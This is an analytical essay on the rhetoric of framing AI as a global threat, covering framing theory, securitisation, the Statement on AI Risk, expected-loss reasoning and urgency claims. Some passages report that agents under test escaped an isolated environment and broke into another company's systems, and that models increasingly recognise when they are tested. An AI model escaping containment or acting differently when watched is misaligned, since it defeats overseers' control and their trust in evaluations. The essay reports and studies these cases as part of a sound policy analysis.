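# Rhetoric and ideology in framing AI as a global problem that needs a global solution

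## What it means to frame AI as a global problem

Company heads, campaigners, scholars and governments often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a problem for the whole world. They claim that AI endangers everyone, that time is short, and that no country can deal with the danger alone, so the world must act together. Different speakers stress different parts of this argument. At the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, in July 2023, Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, called for global governance because "AI knows no borders", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Two years later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, stressed the urgency, telling the council, "The window is closing to shape AI", according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). By September 2026, the heads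 of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the same council for safeguards on the technology they build, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A danger can threaten every country but be decades away, or it can be imminent but manageable through laws that a few governments could pass on their own. The inference marked by "therefore" also needs an argument. Together, the claims and the inference form the global-problem framing, which presents AI as a danger to everyone that only coordination among states can address. Its main rival is the race framing, which presents AI as a contest between states, above all the United States and China, that one side must win.

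### The technology and the dangers

Both framings concern mainly frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and producing pictures. As "agents", they can also carry out longer pieces of work with little human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of more than 100 experts, found that the programming tasks agents could reliably finish grew within a year from those taking a human programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and agents can now finish much longer tasks. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese,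 can afford to work at the frontier.

People who think AI could be dangerous worldwide usually have in mind loss of control, misuse or concentration of power. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not yet do this, though they were improving in relevant abilities and more often recognised when someone was testing them. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised this only afterwards. The incident falls short of loss of control, which requires that control be hard to regain, but it makes the worry easier to picture. Misuse means that people do harm with AI on purpose. In 2025 several developers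 added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Concentration of power is the worry that the company or state with the best systems will dominate everyone else. Guterres raised it at the Security Council in 2025, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records, and the company heads raised it there a year later.

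The evidence for these dangers varies widely in quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence that criminals and groups with links to governments already use AI in cyberattacks. For dangers that depend on AI's future abilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early, or leave their citizens exposed if they wait for proof. Because the evidence leaves so much uncertain, people's views of these dangers depend heavily on how speakers describe them.

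### Framing

To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, in a way that suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. This is the standard definition, which the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*. Salient aspects are easier for an audience to notice, find meaningful or remember. According to Entman, frames define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and propose a remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, though many sentences perform none. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign countries. Reporters treated civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

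What a speaker leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described, equally accurately, as "400 people will die".

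Now take an invented sentence about AI:

> Rival companies and governments are building machines that nobody can reliably control. They are gambling with the lives of billions of people who never agreed to the bet, and only a treaty that binds every nation can stop them.

And here are the same facts, rivalry and poor control, told as a national race:

> Our rivals are building the same machines we are, and they will not wait for anyone to learn how to control them. A government that slows down now risks its people's freedom, and only building faster can keep those people safe.

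| Function | Global-problem framing | Race framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines beyond control threaten everyone | A rival may get the stronger machines first |
| Cause | Competition among companies and states | The rival's refusal to wait |
| Moral judgement | The builders wrongly risk other people's lives | Leaders who hesitate fail their own citizens |
| Remedy | A treaty that binds every nation | Faster building at home |

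The first speaker presents competition as the problem to solve and the poor state of control over AI as the emergency. The second accepts competition as a given and mentions poor control only in a remark about the other side's haste. Both also leave out inconvenient points. The first doesn't mention the benefits of AI or what one government could do with ordinary laws, while the second omits that the winner would also own machines that nobody can reliably control.

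The choice between the two depends partly on questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them well yet: how badly control might fail, whether the rival would slow down if we did, and whether inspectors could detect a breach of the treaty. It also depends on a moral judgement about whose safety the speaker puts first. A speaker could use either sentence for what scholars of international relations call securitisation, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures in response.

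The race framing is the older one in much of the press. Researchers at CSET, a centre for the study of technology and security at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles about AI from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for competitive language such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles using such language grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used it to explain the state of the world. In the United States, those who used it to urge a change of policy came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The sample is small and only in English, so it is weak evidence of how the Chinese discuss the matter. CSET's researchers worried that talk of an arms race could lead governments to neglect safety, and so help to bring about the situation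 it describes.

A framing can also become fixed in a single term. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, points out that once a term such as "affirmative action" has caught on, anyone who uses a different one risks sounding ignorant. "Loss of control" may be becoming such a term. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in a Californian law, a bill before the US Senate, a European code of practice and company safety policies. It also says that the people who must act on the phrase share no workable understanding of what it means. Legislators who agree to use it can therefore have different dangers in mind.

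Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it, because they bring their own beliefs to what they read. People can also use frames without trying to mislead anyone. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million social media posts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The professionals used frames to keep up with the news, talk to colleagues and family, decide who was responsible for what, and weigh one goal against another. The interviewees were English speakers found through LinkedIn events, and half lived in the United States, so this finding may not extend to the general public. Anthis and colleagues also describe "framing contests", in which people pit frames against each other to further their interests. One of the main contests they found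 was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

### Who speaks

The companies, most prominently Anthropic and OpenAI, are the oddest participants in that contest because they build the technology they warn about. Among safety campaigners, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are known for short, widely signed public statements, including open letters that ask for a pause or a slower pace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene, and it wants a global "off switch" for its development.

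Accelerationists want the opposite. Their best-known text is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes technology can solve every material problem and sees regulators as an obstacle. Critical scholars reject both camps. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for instance, focus first on the harms AI already does to marginalised communities, and defend the right to refuse to build a harmful system.

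*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR and concludes that all three treat the future as fixed unless their own remedy is adopted. The paper examines only one text from each camp, and its conclusion fits DAIR least well, since DAIR's researchers insist that people can reshape or reject the technology. But the comparison shows that critics of the global-problem framing also frame AI in terms of a problem, someone to blame and a solution.

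Governments are harder to classify, because the same government may use both framings. Reuters reported that China's representative told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", which frames AI as a common danger. At home, Chinese leaders treat AI as a tool of national development and social stability, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev. The American position has moved toward the race framing, and a January 2025 executive order declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI. Britain has mostly spoken of a shared danger, and hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

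The main speakers on AI at the United Nations are the Secretary-General and the members of the Security Council, now joined by an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN speakers tend to present AI's dangers alongside its benefits for poorer countries. They called AI a "double-edged sword" in the September 2025 debate, according to the UN's record, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. UN officials work for a global institution, so a problem that only global institutions can solve is good for their standing.

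These are the main texts and occasions in order:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a halt to the training of advanced AI.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- July 2023: the UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
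- November 2023: governments at the Bletchley summit issue a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- January 2025: the first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- January 2025: the US government issues the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.
- September 2025: the Security Council holds an open debate on AI.
- October 2025: hundreds of public figures call for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
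- February 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- September 2026: Anthropic, preparing to sell shares, tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- September 2026: the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI address the Security Council.

### Rhetoric and ideology

Rhetoric is the means by which speech or writing persuades. Many people use the word as an insult, and distrust of rhetoric is old. In the *Gorgias*, Plato opposed it to the search for truth and treated it as persuasion without knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that Aristotle, who had a higher opinion of rhetoric, defined it as the ability to see what could persuade in a given case. He thought a speech could persuade through the speaker's character, the listeners' emotions or the argument itself. Warnings about AI use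 all three. A company head who warns against the company's own product gains credibility by seeming to speak against their own interest. The word "extinction" frightens people. "AI knows no borders" is a premise meant to support the conclusion that national rules are not enough.

Aristotle also distinguished speeches in court, about what somebody did, from speeches in the assembly, about what the city should do next. Warnings about AI belong to the second kind. No witness can testify to a catastrophe that has not happened, so listeners rely more on their trust in the speaker. Calling such a speech rhetorical does not imply that its claims are true or false.

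"Ideology" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) lists so many uses, from a comprehensive worldview to false beliefs that support illegitimate power, that it questions whether they amount to one concept. Two senses are enough here, and they match the descriptive and pejorative uses that *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) distinguishes. In the neutral sense, an ideology is a connected set of beliefs and values that guides political judgement, so everybody with settled political views has one. In the critical sense, it is a set of beliefs that hides or justifies someone's power. This report uses the neutral sense when it discusses the worldviews of the speakers, whether they are campaigners, accelerationists or critical scholars. It uses the critical sense only when it asks who gains from a framing, because calling a framing ideological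 in that sense is an accusation that needs evidence.

Buchanan and Levinson also take from the philosopher Raymond Geuss three ways of criticising an ideology, which are to object to how people came to accept the beliefs, to what the beliefs do in society, or to where they came from. For example, a critic of the belief that AI could kill everyone might say that it rests on poor evidence, that it strengthens the companies that repeat it, or that it spread because wealthy people paid to spread it. Only the first objection bears directly on whether AI could kill everyone, since a belief can strengthen a company and still be correct. A discreditable origin is a reason to stop taking a belief on trust, but it doesn't change the independent evidence, so some critics go too far when they treat it as reason enough to drop the belief. Buchanan and Levinson also stress that critics live in the society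 they criticise, and their judgement may be just as distorted as anyone else's.

A speaker's motives therefore don't show whether a framing is true. A locksmith profits from warning about burglars, but the warning may still be accurate. A campaigner who gives up a career out of fear of AI shows sincerity, but not how likely the danger is. Motive does matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on, as when a company describes an unreleased model that nobody outside has examined. The right response then is to ask for outside evidence. The same rule applies to critics of the warnings. Someone who dismisses talk of extinction as marketing defines a problem (distraction from present harms), names a cause (corporate interest), passes a judgement (bad faith) and implies a remedy (attend to something else), and needs the same evidence for each as the people who give the warnings.

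## Presenting AI as a threat to civilisation

Securitisation happens when somebody presents a danger as a security matter and others agree. It does not depend on how many people the danger kills. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on how people argue about AI and national security, gives the example of a coal power station near a border that kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it. But if a missile from the same country killed five people, the neighbour might well consider bombing the launch site. People who warn that AI could end civilisation are trying to securitise AI on the largest possible scale.

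### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The standard account of the process is in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, an issue can lie outside politics altogether, or it can be an ordinary political matter, which governments handle through laws, budgets and public argument. Securitisation lifts it above those ordinary rules. The steps are these:

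1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces a threat to its existence.
2. The speaker identifies what has to survive. This is the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the climate.
3. The speaker claims that normal procedures cannot cope and asks for exceptional measures, such as emergency powers or the use of force.
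4. An audience, which may be the public or a small political or military elite, accepts or refuses.

Until the audience accepts, the speaker has made only what the book calls a "securitising move".

The model borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances perform actions instead of describing them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding enters a marriage by saying it. Such an utterance can succeed or fail, but it is neither true nor false. Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007) lists three conditions that, according to the 1998 book, help a security claim succeed. The speaker has to follow the "grammar of security", a story about survival and urgency in which this problem comes before all others. The speaker also has to hold a position that makes the audience likely to believe the claim, and the alleged threat has to have features that support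 it. Warnings about AI meet the second condition well, since some of the field's most honoured scientists give them. They meet the third less well, because software that nobody has built yet offers much less to point to than an army on the border.

The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. A successful securitisation shows that a portrayal persuaded people, so calling a warning a securitising move does not refute it. The Copenhagen scholars preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics where possible, because leaders can use an emergency to escape legal limits. Some of their critics reply that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment, and people who fear AI could say the same about it.

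Stritzel mainly objects that the Copenhagen School puts too much weight on the wording of a security claim and too little on the social setting that gives the words their force. He also argues that the School wavers between treating securitisation as a single utterance and as a process between speaker and audience, and that researchers cannot always tell which audience matters most or exactly when it counts as persuaded. This is a serious gap for AI, because a company head who warns of catastrophe addresses legislators, investors, engineers and foreign governments all at once. Investors may hear mainly that the product is powerful, while a legislator may believe in the danger and still refuse to suspend any rules in response. The theory provides no way to determine whether such a mixed response counts as successful securitisation.

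### When humanity is the thing to be saved

In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver extended the model to referent objects larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a creed or all of humanity, and called this macrosecuritisation. They argue that this is harder to achieve because states easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect humanity struggles to find an audience. Humanity has no world parliament to vote emergency powers and no foreign enemy to unite it.

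The political scientist Nathan Sears made the fullest study of attempts to present a problem as a threat to civilisation. His ten cases included the 1940s plan to put atomic energy under international control, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he found that two stories competed in each case, one in which the technology or problem endangers everyone and another in which falling behind endangers the nation. The global attempt failed where the national story won. The abstract of his dissertation, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, identifies consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central factor in the outcome. He counted the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes.

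Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are more pessimistic than Sears and hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They disagree partly because Sears splits nuclear weapons into several cases and they do not. His explanation also needs some caution. It rests on only ten cases, and he defines failure as a state response that is too weak to secure humankind. Great powers that agree to put a common danger first have already supplied much of that response, so the cause he identifies overlaps with the effect.

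*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies both ideas to 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. Most of the technical experts described a danger to humanity, while government texts mostly described a danger to the nation. The researchers divide the government texts' language into two kinds. Threat-based language identifies an enemy and an emergency, and calls for exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes conditions that might lead to harm and precautions that would make it less likely. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, is an example of the first. Of the passages the researchers coded in it, 10.67 per cent were about militarisation and 3.34 per cent about regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI,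 an example of the second, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. The researchers chose the texts themselves, and their counts show what the writers stressed but do not measure whether readers accepted it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the language of risk because it leads to steadier and more cooperative policy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see a danger in it. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk is only a possible future harm, and the number of possible harms is unlimited. If governments treat every one as a security matter, exceptional politics could become permanent. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, which they say leads to global surveillance.

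The dispute is easier to settle if each measure is considered separately. Biden's order made developers of very large models report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug and aircraft makers have similar duties, and that governments didn't have to declare an emergency to impose them. They think a state probably would have to declare one to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability.

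### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known attempt to place AI among the dangers to humanity is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

"Mitigating" means making something less severe, so the word is acceptable both to people who want AI development to stop and to people who want to build the same systems with better tests. "Halting" would have lost the companies' support. As a verbal noun, "mitigating" also needs no subject, and the sentence doesn't specify whether governments, companies or the United Nations should act. The phrase "from AI" presents extinction as a natural hazard, like a flood from a river, and leaves out the people who build AI, although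 several of those directing the work signed the statement. Readers also have to infer that "extinction" means human extinction.

The most argumentative word is "other", because calling pandemics and nuclear war *other* societal-scale risks assumes that extinction from AI is already one, which sceptics dispute. The comparisons lend that assumption credibility, since pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed large numbers of people, whereas the case for extinction by AI rests on arguments about the future. A pandemic can start without anyone intending it, but a nuclear war normally takes a government's decision, so the pair covers both an AI system that slips out of control and one that somebody misuses. The nuclear example also brings treaties and inspectors to mind without any signatory having to ask for them. The word "alongside" puts AI only on a par with the other risks, which makes it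 easier for a specialist in disease or disarmament to sign.

The word "extinction" is at least clear. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Philosophers usually count a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential risk too, even if people survive it. The Statement refers instead to extinction, which is narrower, more frightening and harder to substantiate.

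The Statement gave no probability, date or remedy. The open letter of March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so anyone who signed it was backing a particular policy. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested a single sentence for the next attempt because it could draw a broader consensus, and it did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, although they compete with one another. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many signatories had none of the tech executives' potential self-interest, which weakens the charge that the Statement was an industry exercise. But the signatures are evidence only of agreement about how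 serious the danger is, and the signatories could still want opposite laws.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Statement as threat-based macrosecuritisation because it speaks of extinction, calls for urgent action and invokes nuclear war. This reads too much into the Statement. They define threat-based speech as speech that justifies exceptional measures, but the signatories asked for no measures. "Risk", "mitigating" and "priority" are the vocabulary of public administration. The Statement is closer to an incomplete securitising move, since it declares a danger to survival but leaves others to say which rules should be set aside.

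The first official responses were mild and stayed within ordinary politics. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government was looking at the Statement "very carefully". That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, took up the subject, which Bareis and Ackerl cite in arguing that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy.

### Why the stakes dominate

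A danger that may never occur can rank beside pandemics, which certainly will, if dangers are ranked by expected loss. This is the probability of a danger multiplied by the number of lives it would take. A hypothetical disaster with a 50 per cent chance of killing 10 million people has an expected loss of 5 million lives, while a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive has an expected loss of 8.2 million. By this measure, extinction is the graver danger, although it is 500 times less likely.

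| Danger | Probability | Who is counted | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disaster | 50% | 10 million people | 5 million |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8.2 billion living people | 8.2 million |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 8.2 billion living people | 820,000 |
| Extinction | 0.01% | The living and 1 trillion future people | About 101 million |

The third row reverses the order. If only living people count, the two dangers are equal when the probability of extinction is about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,640. Below that, the large disaster deserves more concern. So the ranking depends on whether the true probability is nearer one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, a difference few people can grasp intuitively.

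The last row reverses the result again because it also counts future people. A trillion is only an illustrative number, but with it the break-even probability falls to about one in 200,000, and a larger number would lower it further. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, think those lives should be counted. Others deny that people who never come to exist have lost anything. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that the dominant school in the study of existential risk builds such values into its definition of the term, although most of humanity does not share them. This objection does not affect the first three rows. Someone who cares only about people now alive still has reason to worry about extinction if its probability is above 0.06 per cent.

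The table ranks dangers but doesn't compare policies for reducing them. Suppose a treaty would cut the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, saving 820,000 lives in expectation. A programme that halved the chance of the large disaster would save 2.5 million, so it would be the better choice even though extinction is the larger danger. A speaker who argues from high stakes that a danger is a "global priority" also has to show that somebody can reduce the risk, and by how much.

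### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of this depends on the probability of extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no one has a usable estimate. A forecaster can justify an estimate from past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. A forecaster can also derive one from a trusted model. This works for asteroids because the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones are well understood, but no such model exists for how a technology will develop and how governments will respond. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

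Estimates of extinction risk vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk from AI at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to make out on the organisers' graph. Few people changed their minds. Both medians are well above the break-even point of 0.06 per cent, so anyone who trusts either group should rank extinction above the invented disaster. The lowest superforecasters' estimates may well be below that point.

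Past performance can't show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second therefore exaggerates every rare danger, some of them enormously. Because such events hardly ever come up, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, or around a trillion under another, to show with confidence that the first forecaster is better. They add that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, so experts as a group may lean towards high estimates.

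Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know how to use estimates of the probability of doom. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put that probability at only 15 per cent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a 15 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to an expected 1.2 billion deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the substance of the Statement on AI Risk, but they praise it as "admirably blunt" because it doesn't give a probability.

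Their case against the probability estimates is strong, but the conclusion they draw from it is weaker. They argue that governments should refuse to restrict AI development, partly because restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk. As a reader commented beneath the essay, that is itself a forecast about an unprecedented danger. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is small. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI but concludes more modestly that analysts should add methods for handling uncertainty that do not require a probability.

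Others argue that there is no evidence for the threat at all. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that for AI to cause extinction, it would have to improve itself in a sustained way, become strategically aware, and acquire lethal aims that nobody could correct. He wrote that researchers had observed none of this in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. He added that people had designed every major advance, and that gains were shrinking while spending rose. To show that gains were shrinking, he cites MMLU, a test on which models gained 16.1 points in 2021 but 3.6 in 2025. This is poor evidence of a slowdown, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and the best models were already close to that.

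A year later, El Louadi's claim needs revising. He had argued that if AI were beginning to drive its own progress, each advance would take less human effort. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. People still direct that research, so this is not the runaway process Good imagined, but there is now some evidence for the first link. On strategic awareness, the international review of the science published in early 2026 found that models were recognising more often when they were being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that summer showed that a developer can fail to notice its own models leaving a test environment. The last link, an AI system pursuing lethal aims that people prove unable to correct, has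 not been observed.

How reassuring that is depends on when the evidence would appear if the theory were right. For most of those sixty years no machine came near the abilities in question, so the machines' good behaviour is almost no evidence against the theory. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about deaths. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to present systems rather than the ones people fear.

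In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) rejects the demand for proof, because the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was about one in 100. Price also cites commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could destroy the species. Applied to everyone alive, that limit is an expected loss of 820 lives.

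Price expects the reply that on this reasoning any sufficiently horrible story, however far-fetched, could stop any project, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". He answers that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to trust those estimates, so he can't use them to answer their objection. He does better with the weaker premise that nobody has shown the risk to be below his very low bar. Critics who dismiss the danger outright would have to show that the risk is that low, and the unreliability of the forecasts weakens their case as much as it weakens the case for alarm.

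Both sides want an uneven burden of proof, but they disagree about who should bear it. Price would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real danger, as an emergency room does with heart attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of laws that limit people's freedom, and they want whoever proposes such a law to justify it to the people it would burden. Each rule suits a different decision. Price's is enough to justify research, outside testing and emergency plans, which do little harm if the fear proves groundless, but not a halt to AI development. Waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm, and there was good reason to think the seals would then hold. Nobody knows of an equally harmless and dependable precaution for AI, so those who want a halt also have to show what harm it would do and why it would work.

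## Saying that time is short

Anyone who wants governments to act on AI this year has to argue that AI is dangerous and that action can't wait. Speakers argue for urgency by setting a deadline, warning that the window for action is closing, describing the present as a crossroads, saying that AI is developing faster than the rules for it, or presenting what is coming as inevitable.

### Ways to hurry a decision

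The plainest way to say that time is short is to set a deadline. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres made his request in November 2026. A deadline can be useful because officials tend to put off whatever has no date. But it also shifts the debate from whether to do something to whether it will be ready in time, and it rules out any proposal that nobody can draft by then, however good. Listeners can at least ask why the speaker chose that date, and see later whether missing it did any harm.

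The claim that the window for acting on AI is closing comes with no date, so a speaker can repeat it every year without being proved wrong. It also shifts the burden of proof to people who want more study, who must now show that there will still be time to act when they finish. The claim is sometimes true. For example, once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, and a government that wanted to restrict that model has missed its chance. Listeners can assess the claim if the speaker names an event like this, but otherwise they can't tell whether they have six months or twenty years to act.

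People who describe AI as a crossroads decide which compromises their audience won't consider. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, announced that "humanity faces a fork". It described one path on which machines replace people in ever more roles and power gathers in unaccountable institutions, and another on which trustworthy AI strengthens people and their communities. Hardly anyone would choose the first, so this framing leaves little to discuss. But a country could automate its warehouses while keeping machines out of its courts, or try something in one region before another.

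The most common way to say that time is short is probably to complain that technology is outrunning its rules. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) appears under the line that most institutions, including governments, "can't keep up". Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters from 2026 and found that all four responded at least partly to the pace of AI, although two were mainly about outside testing and one about human rights. This language makes a legislature that wants two years of hearings look negligent, and it favours bodies that can write rules in weeks, usually companies and government departments. But the difference in speed matters only where the old rules fail. Fraud laws still apply to fraud committed with a cloned voice, but few existing laws were written with AI systems that help to build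 their successors in mind.

The claim that AI is inevitable differs from the others because it can also be a reason to do nothing. If machines cleverer than people are certain to arrive, people can only adapt, and the companies building the machines no longer have to justify doing so. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the idea back to 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. They also cite Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for leadership. Once a government has spent money on the promise of AI, it wants a return, which helps make the prediction come true.

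Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that when the future looks fixed, only extreme policies remain, from central control to no regulation. This treats two different claims as one. People who say "it will happen unless we stop it" are making a conditional forecast and want others to act, whereas "it will happen whatever we do" gives people a reason to give up. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter counters the second claim by listing things societies have held back from, including human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. These examples show that restraint is possible, though it may be harder when companies earn billions from a technology, as none did from human cloning.

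### Three appeals

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted the six-month pause to begin at once, to be public and verifiable, and to include every major developer. If that failed, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Institute stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof, but here developers would have to prove that their systems were safe.

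OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them. The signatories quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now." They gave no reason why a six-month pause would be long enough. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research, and few legislatures could deliver all of that in six months.

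The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the first to sign. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on it, and the labs did not adopt the pause. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* recounts their objection that the trouble with AI was the present concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression and the waste of energy, and never that machines were becoming too powerful.

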